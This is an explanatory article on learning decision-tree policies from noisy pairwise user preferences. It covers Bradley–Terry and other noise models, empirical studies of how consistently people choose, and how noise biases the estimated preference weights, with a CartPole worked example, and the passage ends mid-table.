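# Learning decision-tree policies from noisy user preferences

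## What does it mean to fit a decision tree to a person's preferences?

A decision-tree policy applies yes/no tests to the current situation, and each branch of the tree ends in an action. Fitting a tree to a person's preferences means searching for one that does its task well and has the properties the person wants, such as being short enough to check by hand. The person compares pairs of trees and says which they prefer, and a program infers from these choices how much weight they put on each property. People choose inconsistently, so the program can infer the wrong weights and therefore pick the wrong tree.

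### Policies and trees

Decision-tree policies belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in every state.

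Many policies are neural networks with thousands of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why the agent acts as it does. A person can read a small decision tree by starting at the top, checking whether the test there holds in the current state, following the matching branch, and repeating this until a leaf gives the action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 88 works that make policies readable by design or by imitation. Decision trees are the most common form, used in 27 of them.

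The usual toy example is CartPole, which Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page documents. A pole is attached to a cart by a free hinge, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state is made up of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent earns one point per step. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed, so the maximum score is 500.

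Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, evolved a rule for this task that reached 500 with only two tests. As a tree it looks like this:

```
Is the pole angle greater than -0.02?
|-- no:  push left
|-- yes: Is the angular velocity greater than -0.30?
         |-- no:  push left
         |-- yes: push right
```

This tree has three leaves and a depth of 2, meaning that its longest path has two tests. A neural network that the same researchers trained for comparison also reached 500, with more than 30,000 parameters.

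### Why reward does not settle the choice

CartPole has plenty of other good trees. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, got close to the maximum with four leaves. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained trees of up to 1,024 leaves to imitate neural networks and found that the CartPole tree grew much larger than the task required. They then pruned it, and one of the last cuts took it from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance.

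Size is only one of the differences. The three-leaf tree above never tests the cart's position, even though the run ends if the cart goes too far. Someone responsible for the cart might well want a tree that tests position, and might accept a few more leaves to get one.

Statisticians call this abundance of near-equal models the Rashomon effect. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, study it for trees that classify data. They compute a large set of near-optimal trees and let the user choose one based on its fairness, inputs or structure. Even with only 20 yes/no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found a stricter version of the effect in policies. They trained neural networks on the same expert examples and obtained policies that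 relied on different inputs but behaved identically in the environment, so reward cannot be used to choose between them.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* that many important user preferences can't be captured by adding a small penalty to the reward for each thing the user dislikes. Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy one part at a time, but these preferences concern the whole tree. For example, whether one more test on the left branch is acceptable depends on how many leaves the right branch already has, so no set of limits on the separate parts adds up to a limit on the whole. The same is true of fairness, because people usually measure it across all paths through the tree together. Users therefore have to judge whole trees to express these preferences.

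### Features, weights and utility

Milani and colleagues built PASTEL, a program that breeds new trees while it questions the user, and they describe every tree by a short list of numbers, its feature vector f. For CartPole the list has four entries: the reward, the depth, the number of leaves, and a 0 or 1 for whether the tree tests one particular measurement. The user has a matching list of true weights, the preference vector θ. A positive weight means that the user wants more of a feature, a negative one that the user wants less. The utility of a tree, meaning how much the user values it, is then the weighted sum

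θ·f = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + θ₄f₄.

We can illustrate the sum with an invented example that compares the three-leaf tree from above with a larger one of depth 5 and twelve leaves. Both score 500, but only the larger tree tests the cart's position. We divide reward by 500, depth by 10 and leaves by 20 to put the features on similar scales. An auditor wants a tree small enough to remember, while an operator cares much more about whether the tree tests the cart's position.

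| | Reward | Depth | Leaves | Tests cart position | Utility for auditor | Utility for operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-leaf tree | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.315 | 0.365 |
| Twelve-leaf tree | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.220 | 0.690 |
| Auditor's weights | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | | |
| Operator's weights | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | | |

For the auditor the small tree comes to 0.4 − 0.04 − 0.045 + 0 = 0.315 and the large one to 0.4 − 0.10 − 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.220, so the small tree wins. The operator's weights reverse the order. Both people value reward equally, and both trees earn the same reward, so the whole disagreement comes from the other three features. (Utilities are comparable only within a column. The operator's 0.365 does not mean that the operator likes the small tree more than the auditor does.)

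The linear form makes the result easy to inspect, since the user sees one weight per property. But it assumes that the list contains everything about a tree that affects the user's choice, and that the weights stay fixed while the questions go on. Milani and colleagues name fixed, linear preferences as a limitation of their work. Linearity is a smaller problem than a missing feature, because the designer can choose the features. For example, someone who is indifferent to size up to ten leaves and hates anything beyond that has a linear preference over the feature "leaves in excess of ten". But if the auditor also cares whether the thresholds are round numbers and the list has no entry for that, the auditor's answers will appear erratic even when they are consistent.

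This could easily happen with leaf count, which Ringer and Tokic use as their measure of interpretability. They concede that people may find a larger tree easier to read than a smaller one if the larger tree's tests concern things they understand.

### Why users compare trees instead of scoring them

The direct way to learn θ would be to ask the user for it, or for a score for each tree. Both require the user to put exact numbers on trade-offs that most people have never quantified. *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on finding a person's favourite option, gives the example that people can easily prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake but would struggle to say why a slice should be rated 7 and not 8. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, add that comparisons spare people from keeping an absolute scale consistent across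 questions, which tends to make their answers less variable.

Some measurements support this. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged paintings in matched scoring and comparison tasks, and the comparisons did better on all four overall diagnostics. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators compared captions faster than they rated them. They also agreed with one another more when comparing, even after the researchers converted each person's ratings into the comparisons those ratings implied.

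Comparisons do not always have this advantage. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that simple thumbs-up ratings can be cheaper and easier to collect, and that comparisons are most useful for ordering the top contenders once those are known. That use fits the choice among good trees fairly well. However, people can take in a painting or a caption in a moment but need longer to read two decision trees, so the gains in speed may not carry over.

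### From utility to answers

A pairwise comparison shows the user two options and asks which one the user prefers. Write Δ for the feature difference, the feature vector of the first option minus that of the second. The user's gain in utility from the first option is then θ·Δ. A perfectly consistent user would pick the first option whenever this number is positive. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces that certainty with a probability:

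P(user prefers the first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·Δ)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the user picks the option with higher utility. At β = 0 the user is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows the user comes closer to always picking the better one.

If the auditor sees the three-leaf tree first and the twelve-leaf tree second, the feature difference is Δ = (0, −0.3, −0.45, −1), and θ·Δ = 0.06 + 0.135 − 0.1 = 0.095, the gap between the two utilities in the table. With β = 10, the probability that the auditor picks the small tree is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.95)), or about 72%. The operator's gap is much wider, 0.325 in favour of the large tree, and at the same β the operator picks that tree about 96% of the time. So in this model people make most of their mistakes when the two utilities are close, which is also when a mistake loses the least utility.

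Bewley and Lecue use Thurstone's model, an older alternative that has a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They say the two models often behave alike in practice.

### What comparisons can and cannot determine

β and θ appear in the formula only as a product. If we double the auditor's weights to (0.8, −0.4, −0.6, 0.2) and halve β to 5, the probabilities for every pair of trees stay the same, so no number of answers can determine β and θ separately. A small product could mean that the user has strong preferences but answers carelessly, or has weak preferences and answers carefully.

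The direction of θ, meaning the ratios between the weights, is a different matter. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β θ·Δ,

so the log-odds of an answer are proportional to the utility gap. Suppose two trees differ only in that the first tests the cart's position. The auditor's log-odds for choosing it are 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. Suppose two others differ only in that the first has ten leaves fewer, a difference of 0.5 on the rescaled feature. The log-odds are now 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. Divide one by the other and β cancels: avoiding ten extra leaves is worth one and a half times as much to the auditor as a test of the cart's position. Enough varied pairs fix all the ratios in this way. The pairs do have to vary, though. The two trees in the table earn equal reward, so no answer about them carries any information on the weight of reward.

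Only the direction of θ matters for choosing a tree, because multiplying θ by a positive constant multiplies every tree's utility by that constant and doesn't change the ranking of the trees. Researchers can therefore set the length of θ by convention. Milani and colleagues scale their simulated users' weights so that the absolute values sum to 1, as in the table. *DT-PBO* has the same ambiguity, since only the ratio between the noise in the answers and the assumed spread of utilities affects its estimate.

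### Three jobs for a tree

Research on trees and preferences uses the word "tree" for three different objects, and noise does its damage in a different place in each.

In PASTEL, the decision tree is the policy. It takes a state as input, and its leaves hold actions. The user compares whole trees, and a separate vector θ models the user.

In *DT-PBO*, the tree is the model of the user's preferences. It takes a description of an option, and each leaf holds an estimate of how much the user values the options that reach it, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. The program builds the tree directly from comparisons between options, choosing at each node the test that best separates the winners from the losers.

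Bewley and Lecue use a tree as a reward function, which takes a state and an action as input and holds a reward at each leaf. A person compares pairs of recordings of an agent's behaviour, and the program infers rewards that would explain the person's choices. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on those rewards. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) applies these trees to flying, as a compromise between linear models, which are not expressive enough, and neural networks, which are hard to interpret.

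Wrong answers can put a tree's tests in the wrong places when the tree represents preferences or rewards. When the tree is the policy, they instead distort the estimate of the user's weights, θ̂. The program computes θ̂ from the answers alone and recommends the tree with the highest θ̂·f. The auditor of the example, with β = 10, picks the twelve-leaf tree in about 28 of every 100 such comparisons, and nothing in the data marks those answers as wrong. Each one shifts θ̂ towards weights that penalise size less and favour testing the cart's position more. If a short series of questions produces enough of these answers, the program recommends the twelve-leaf tree to the auditor.

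## In what ways are people's answers noisy, and how noisy are they?

The estimate that the auditor gets 28 in every 100 answers wrong assumes that β equals 10 and that the auditor errs only because the two trees are close in utility. Real people also press the wrong button, get tired, favour whichever option they see first and change their minds. Some of these errors cancel out as a program collects more answers. Others push the answers in one direction, so more answers only make the program more confident in the wrong weights.

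### Random errors

β and θ enter the Bradley–Terry model only as a product, so β has no meaning until the scale of utility is fixed. The table shows how often a user picks the better option.

| | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 51% | 52% | 57% |
| β = 5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| β = 10 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| β = 30 | 82% | 95% | 99.99% |

If the absolute weights sum to 1, as in the auditor's example, and every feature runs from 0 to 1, no gap can exceed 1. On that scale, a user with β = 1 is close to guessing and answers correctly only 73% of the time even at the widest possible gap. If the designer had put utility on a scale of 0 to 100 instead, a user with β = 1 would rarely err. Two papers that report β = 10 may therefore have simulated very different users. An error rate at a stated gap is easier to compare. If p is the share of correct answers at that gap,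 then β = ln(p / (1 − p)) / gap, so a user who is right 90% of the time at a gap of 0.1 has a β of about 22.

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, use the normal-curve alternative that Bewley and Lecue also chose. They help people choose among policies that trade off several objectives. They assume that the user perceives each option's utility with a separate random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever option looks better. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2 σ, which gives the probit model:

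P(user prefers the first option) = Φ(θ·Δ / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With σ = 0.12 this nearly reproduces β = 10, with 72% correct answers at a gap of 0.1 and 96% at a gap of 0.3. The two models part ways on easy questions. At a gap of 0.6, Bradley–Terry noise produces about one error in 400 answers and probit noise about one in 5,000, so a single slip on an easy question pulls harder on a probit estimate.

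Slips have nothing to do with closeness. Someone who misreads which tree is on the left will reverse an easy answer as readily as a hard one. If this happens at a flip rate ε, and the user is otherwise perfect, the share of correct answers is 1 − ε at every gap. Slips on top of Bradley–Terry noise give

P(user prefers the first option) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−β θ·Δ)).

With β = 10 and ε = 0.05, slips lower the share of correct answers at a gap of 0.1 only from 73% to 71%. But they also cap that share at 95%, however wide the gap, so they are easiest to detect on easy questions.

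People may also be unable to see small differences. Suppose a user guesses whenever the utility gap between two trees is below a threshold δ and otherwise answers correctly. With δ = 0.1, the auditor would guess between the three-leaf and twelve-leaf trees, because their utilities differ by only 0.095 for the auditor. The operator, with a gap of 0.325, would always choose correctly. Repeating the question would never reveal which tree is better for the auditor, but pairs with wider gaps can still narrow down the auditor's weights.

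Bradley–Terry noise, probit noise and slips at any rate below one half average out when the same question is asked repeatedly. If an auditor answers a question correctly 72% of the time, the majority of eleven answers will be correct about 94% of the time. This holds only if the errors are independent, and someone who remembers their last answer will tend to repeat it, right or wrong. Zintgraf and colleagues kept contradictory answers in their data, and removing them made no significant difference.

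### Systematic errors

Collecting more answers does not correct short-sighted judgement. A person who watches a recording of an agent may judge it mostly by the last few seconds. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates this by multiplying the reward at each step by γ once for every step that remains. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. The counterpart for decision trees would be a user who reads the top two tests and skips the lower branches, so that even a thousand answers would give no information about those branches.

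Position bias adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever option comes first:

P(user prefers the first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β θ·Δ + b))).

With b = 0.5 and β = 10, the auditor picks the three-leaf tree 81% of the time when it comes first and 61% when it comes second. Shuffling the order brings the average to 71%, close to the 72% of an unbiased auditor, so the designer can turn this systematic error into a nearly harmless random one. The classic evidence comes from web search. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, draw on an eye-tracking study of 36 students, who usually looked at the top two results but were much more likely to click the first than any other. (Search engines try to put the best result first, so some of that preference was deserved.)

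If fatigue only makes people careless, β falls as the session goes on. If β drops from 10 to 5, the auditor answers correctly 62% of the time instead of 72%. The program then needs more answers, but its estimate still approaches the right weights. If tired people instead save effort by considering only one or two features, their answers stay consistent but the estimate becomes wrong.

Preferences can also drift, so that θ changes during the questioning. An auditor might care mainly about size for twenty questions and then, after seeing a few trees that let the cart roll off the track, decide that a position test matters more. A single fit to all forty answers gives weights somewhere in between, which the auditor may never have held. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) models drift as a limited number of sudden switches. It proves that an assistant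 which never receives corrections after it acts makes errors in proportion to its running time, while one that updates after its first error following each switch makes roughly one error per switch. The paper also distinguishes drift from dependence on context. Someone who likes cola in general but wants tea when sleepy has not changed their mind, but a program that records only "likes cola" will wrongly choose cola when they are sleepy.

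A missing feature, as with the round thresholds, can make a consistent user look erratic, and so can a feature whose appeal depends on another feature. Suppose the auditor likes a position test in a six-leaf tree, where it is easy to check, but dislikes one in a fifteen-leaf tree, where it is one more thing to follow. The program shows a pair of six-leaf trees that differ only in that test, then a pair of fifteen-leaf trees that differ in the same way. Both pairs have the same Δ, so the linear model assigns them the same probability, yet the auditor answers them in opposite ways. With equal numbers of both pairs, the best linear fit gives the test a weight of zero and treats the auditor's answers as guesses. Only a new feature, such as "tests position and has fewer than ten leaves", would fix this.

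In the interviews about kidney transplants in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants added up points for each patient, as a linear model does, and others let one prominent feature decide the hard cases. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. One of them had ruled out the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, then decided it mattered as a sign of quality of life.

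### What simulated errors did to learning in 2021

B-Pref was an early attempt to compare several of these errors under the same conditions. As in Bewley and Lecue's work, the learner infers rewards from comparisons between recordings, here short clips. Real people were too slow for repeated testing and nobody could observe their true rewards, so Lee and colleagues programmed simulated teachers to compare the clips. The baseline teacher always prefers the clip with more true reward, and each of the others differs from it in one way.

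| Teacher | Departure from perfect answers |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Bradley–Terry noise with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two clips earn similar reward |
| Skip | Gives no answer when neither clip earns enough reward |
| Myopic | Weights later steps more heavily, with γ = 0.9 |

The researchers trained two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They scored each run against the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with Equal and Skip, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that give wrong answers. On the hardest walking task, with a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip led to better results than perfect answers. Users who admit to a tie seem to do no harm and may help. The researchers also tried label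 smoothing, which trains the learner towards 95% confidence in each answer instead of 100%, but it helped very little against the Mistake teacher.

B-Pref can't show whether slips or closeness noise do more damage, because β = 1 implies a different error rate in every task. If two 50-step walking clips differ by 0.1 reward per step, the total gap is 5 and the Stoc teacher is right 99.3% of the time. If they differ by 0.01 per step, it is right 62% of the time. Neither β = 1 nor the 10% flip rate came from measurements of people.

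### How often people contradict themselves

The best measurements come from questions about who should receive a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people two fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. People saw a short list of values for each patient, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the years already spent waiting. The subject differs greatly from cart-balancing, but the format closely resembles a choice between two feature vectors.

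In the larger of the two studies, participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions on the left or right and the order of their features shuffled. Of 82 recruits, 52 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. The researchers define a person's stability on a question as the share of their answers to it that match their more frequent answer, so it cannot fall below 50%.

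Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on three questions where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% on three controversial questions, where individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. In the smaller study, which had 19 participants, stability was 90% to 95% on the questions designed to be controversial.

If people reversed 13% of their answers at random, they would have done so on the easy questions too, but there they reversed fewer than 1%. The larger study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in under 2% of trials. So slips were rare, and most of the inconsistency came from hard questions. Boerstler and colleagues then fitted Bradley–Terry weights to each person's answers and scaled everyone's weights to the same length. On the controversial questions, people answered more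 consistently when their own weights scored the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Complexity alone did not explain the instability, since one of the easy questions had as many differing features as the controversial ones. Haste did not explain it either, because on one controversial question people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it.

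Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, eight features and three to five sessions. They designed the repeated questions so that in the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. On average people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on questions with more trade-offs. Both studies probably make the general public look more consistent than it is. Of 1,410 initial participants, Keswani and colleagues kept only those who passed every attention check and came back for at least three sessions.

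In a smaller test with longer material, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare two chatbot responses to their own questions. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A lower rate for closer responses fits closeness noise, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be due to chance.

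A person who is right with probability p on each occasion gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to p = 0.8, an error rate of 20%. The error rate may be somewhat lower, since someone who moved to "about the same" on the second occasion also counts as a mismatch. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 13% for the controversial kidney questions. None of these studies had people compare decision trees. Two trees take longer to read than two lists of patient features, so 20% looks like a more cautious guess than 13% for close pairs of trees, and 1% may be too low for easy ones.

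All of these rates measure inconsistency only. A user who always ignores the lower branches would score 100%.

### Evidence of drift

Repeated questions show that people's answers change, but not whether the preferences behind them have changed. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and checked how often those models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. Logistic models agreed on 83% of pairs. As a control, the researchers answered the same questions using a fixed rule with no noise, and models fitted to its separate sessions agreed on only 89%. Much of the apparent change in preferences therefore comes from fitting each model to only about sixty answers.

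Keswani and colleagues have better evidence. The models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew. Small samples can't explain this decline, because every session had the same number of questions. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and the study covered only about two weeks.

They also found that the people who gave stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people might have grown tired, in which case a program should trust their early answers, or they might have worked out what they care about, in which case it should trust the late ones. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that a program would have to ask people for their reasons to tell which it was.

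A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse the more questions people had answered since training.

### Disagreement between people

Disagreement between people can look like inconsistency within each person. On one of the controversial kidney questions, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet the average person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. Most people had a clear preference, but they disagreed about which patient to favour. Fitting one preference vector to the pooled answers would make it seem that people were nearly guessing.

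A system that fits a tree to one user can account for disagreement between users with a separate θ for each person, so that disagreement is not noise. Published rates of annotator disagreement are therefore a poor guide to the β to expect from a single user. They can greatly overstate the noise in one user's answers, as here, or understate it if everyone shares the same bias.

Repeating questions is the direct way to separate a person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which concerns robots that anticipate what people want, every participant judges the same 20 scenarios twice. The paper then gives more weight to participants who repeat their own answers, while preserving differences of opinion between participants. A weakness is that someone who finds the scenarios difficult because they see merit in several actions will count for less than someone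 who follows a crude rule.

### Is Bradley–Terry noise a fair description of people?

With more than two options, the Bradley–Terry model becomes the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that this model assumes people are noisy but unbiased, with the same noise for everyone in every situation. They want models that differ between people, depend on the setting and change during the interaction. They consider B-Pref a step in the right direction but point out that its simulated teachers are based on neither human data nor research into cognitive biases.

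*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model fails to explain what people do when researchers know their reward, researchers can't use it to infer a reward they don't know. The paper's alternative model allows people to be suboptimal in consistent ways, and it predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did. Those experiments used sequences of actions, though, and a single comparison probably leaves less room for habits.

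People may also have no preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that tunes language models to people's judgements. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and the mean rating moved by about 13 points out of 100. Noise that favoured neither side should not have moved the mean so far, though the inconsistent annotators may also have held different views, so the shift need not all be error. Someone who has never thought about whether a tree should test the cart's position could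 well have no preference when answering the first few questions.

Defenders reply that the model works well enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that it has proved useful in practice and is justified by the principle of maximum entropy, roughly because it assumes the least beyond how good people's choices are on average. Lindner and El-Assady concede that simple models keep learning tractable. Even Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. They object when the person had no preference, or when the answers vary with something irrelevant, such as the order of presentation.

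The kidney studies support defenders of the Bradley–Terry model on one important point, because people's errors concentrate on close pairs. Keswani and colleagues read the link between difficulty and instability as a sign that instability is more than random noise, but Bradley–Terry noise predicts this link. Their other findings are harder to explain with this model. People who used more features were less stable, and some people's weights seem to have changed between sessions. A single fixed β and θ per user is therefore a fair approximation for one short session with an attentive user, but a poor one for answers collected over weeks.

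### Making people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer so that their answers would better match the learner's preference model. Their participants compared short paths of a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted a point, coins added points and the goal added 50. A person might judge a path by its partial return, the points collected along the way, or by its regret, the points lost compared with the best possible driving. A path that picks up coins while heading away from the goal can look good on partial return and bad on regret. If the learner is built on one standard and the person uses the other, some answers will look like errors even if the person chose carefully.

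In the first experiment, the interface showed 39 people each path's partial return and 43 others its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Although nobody told the participants to use the numbers, the answers of both groups that saw them fitted the displayed quantity significantly better than the control group's did. The rewards learned from those answers also led to near-optimal driving more often at almost every amount of data. Calculating the displayed numbers requires the true reward function, which a real program doesn't have.

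The researchers next trained people to judge by either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group and 50 comparisons per person. The training again brought answers significantly closer to the intended model, but the learned rewards improved only for regret. When people trained on one game and then answered questions about another, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out and the regret-trained participants reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some combinations of model and task.

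The researchers taught every participant the reward function in advance, so the experiments can't show whether such training would change a person's own preferences. The first experiment should be easier to copy for decision trees than for driving, because a program that fits trees already has each tree's reward, depth and leaf count and can display them even when θ is unknown. But users might then judge by the displayed numbers and stop looking at the tree, which would make their answers more consistent while hiding any preference that the feature list leaves out.

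## How does noise distort the estimated preference vector?

After the user answers a fixed set of comparisons, the program looks for the weights that make those answers most likely. If the answers contain only the noise that the Bradley–Terry model describes, the estimate approaches the true weights as the number of answers grows. If they also contain slips, a habit of picking the tree on the left, or the effects of an unlisted feature, the estimate approaches a different set of weights, and collecting more answers does not correct the error.

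### From answers to weights

Let yᵢ be 1 if the user picked the first tree in comparison i and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the Bradley–Terry probability of picking the first tree. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product

L(θ) = ∏ pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ),

which statisticians call the likelihood. Taking logarithms and putting in the formula for pᵢ gives

ln L(θ) = Σ [ yᵢ β θ·Δᵢ − ln(1 + exp(β θ·Δᵢ)) ].

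This is ordinary logistic regression, with feature differences as inputs and no constant term. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, notes that the log-likelihood is concave, so it has no false peaks and a computer finds the best weights easily. At the peak the slope is zero:

β Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) Δᵢ = 0.

Each answer pushes the estimate along its own Δ, with a force equal to the gap between the answer and its predicted probability. Suppose the current weights imply a 95% chance that the auditor picks the smaller tree. If the auditor picks it, the answer pushes with a force of 0.05. If the auditor picks the larger tree, the answer pushes the other way with a force of 0.95, 19 times as strong. This larger push is correct if errors on easy questions are as rare as the model implies, but it distorts the estimate if the auditor merely misread the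 screen.

Because β and θ appear only as a product, the program estimates βθ and then rescales it. For the auditor with β = 10, βθ is (4, −2, −3, 1).

### What one answer contributes

The log-likelihood also has a curvature, which measures how sharply it falls off around the peak. One comparison contributes

β² p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ,

the Fisher information about θ. Here ΔΔᵀ is the square table of all products of two entries of Δ. The contributions add up over the answers, and the inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in θ̂. If n questions test a single feature j, always with the same difference Δⱼ, this reduces to

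standard error of θ̂ⱼ ≈ 1 / (β |Δⱼ| √(n p(1 − p))).

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. A larger difference Δⱼ reduces the error, but it also makes the answer more predictable, which shrinks p(1 − p). The table applies the formula to the auditor, using questions where the two trees differ in only one feature. The weights and errors in the table are for βθ.

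| Feature | Difference shown | Correct answers | True weight | Standard error, 10 answers | Standard error, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 50 points | 60% | 4 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Depth | 3 levels | 65% | −2 | 2.2 | 0.70 |
| Leaves | 10 leaves | 82% | −3 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Tests cart position | yes or no | 73% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

With ten questions per feature, a session has 40 questions, which leaves the weights very uncertain. The error on the reward weight is larger than the weight itself. In about one session in six, fewer than half of the ten answers would favour the tree with more reward, and the estimated weight would wrongly imply that the auditor dislikes reward. The small number of answers causes these errors, even though the model is working correctly.

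Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this. With d features and n Bradley–Terry answers, the error is at most a constant times √(d/n), apart from a term that depends on the chosen confidence level. But they weight the error by the average of ΔΔᵀ over the questions asked, so the bound is tight only in directions the questions covered.

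### Directions that the questions leave untested

The information along a direction v is β² p(1 − p)(v·Δ)², which is zero when v is perpendicular to Δ. Suppose the rescaled differences in depth and leaves have the ratio 2 to 3 in every question, as they do for the three-leaf and twelve-leaf trees. The answers then determine only the sum 2θ₂ + 3θ₃, which is −1.3 for the auditor. A user with a weight of −0.65 on depth and 0 on leaves would answer every question with the same probabilities as the auditor.

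The two people want different trees, though. Given a tree of depth 5 with six leaves and an otherwise equal tree of depth 4 with sixteen, the auditor prefers the first by 0.13, while the person who cares only about depth prefers the second by 0.065. Depth and leaf count usually rise together, so a program that draws its pairs at random will seldom separate their effects well.

Near-ties can also hide the weight a user gives to an objective. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) studies users who call two policies indistinguishable when their utilities differ by no more than a small threshold. In one example, the first policy scores only on objective 1, and each of the others adds just enough of one further objective to reach the threshold, so the user calls them all equal to the first.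 A learner that takes these answers literally infers that only objective 1 matters, whatever the true weights are.

Some kinds of question give no information about some direction of the preference vector, however many the user answers. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) considers users who state their priorities, such as a cheap and clean hotel, instead of comparing options. The error in the weights falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of statements, but only for the weights relative to their average. Adding the same constant to every weight doesn't affect the probability of any statement, but it can change which option is best. Comparisons between whole trees avoid this problem as long as the entries of Δ don't always sum to zero.

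### Why some noise helps

If an auditor never errs and each question tests one feature, the answers show only the sign of each weight, because the auditor picks the better tree every time whether the feature is worth 0.1 or 0.4. A noisy auditor errs less often when the gap in value between two trees is larger, so the error rates also show the size of the gap. The log-odds of a correct choice are 1.0 for a position test and 1.5 for ten fewer leaves.

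We can use the information formula to quantify this. Suppose β is known and the goal is to estimate the auditor's weight of 0.1 on the position test with a standard error of 0.01, using only questions about that feature.

| β | Correct answers | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
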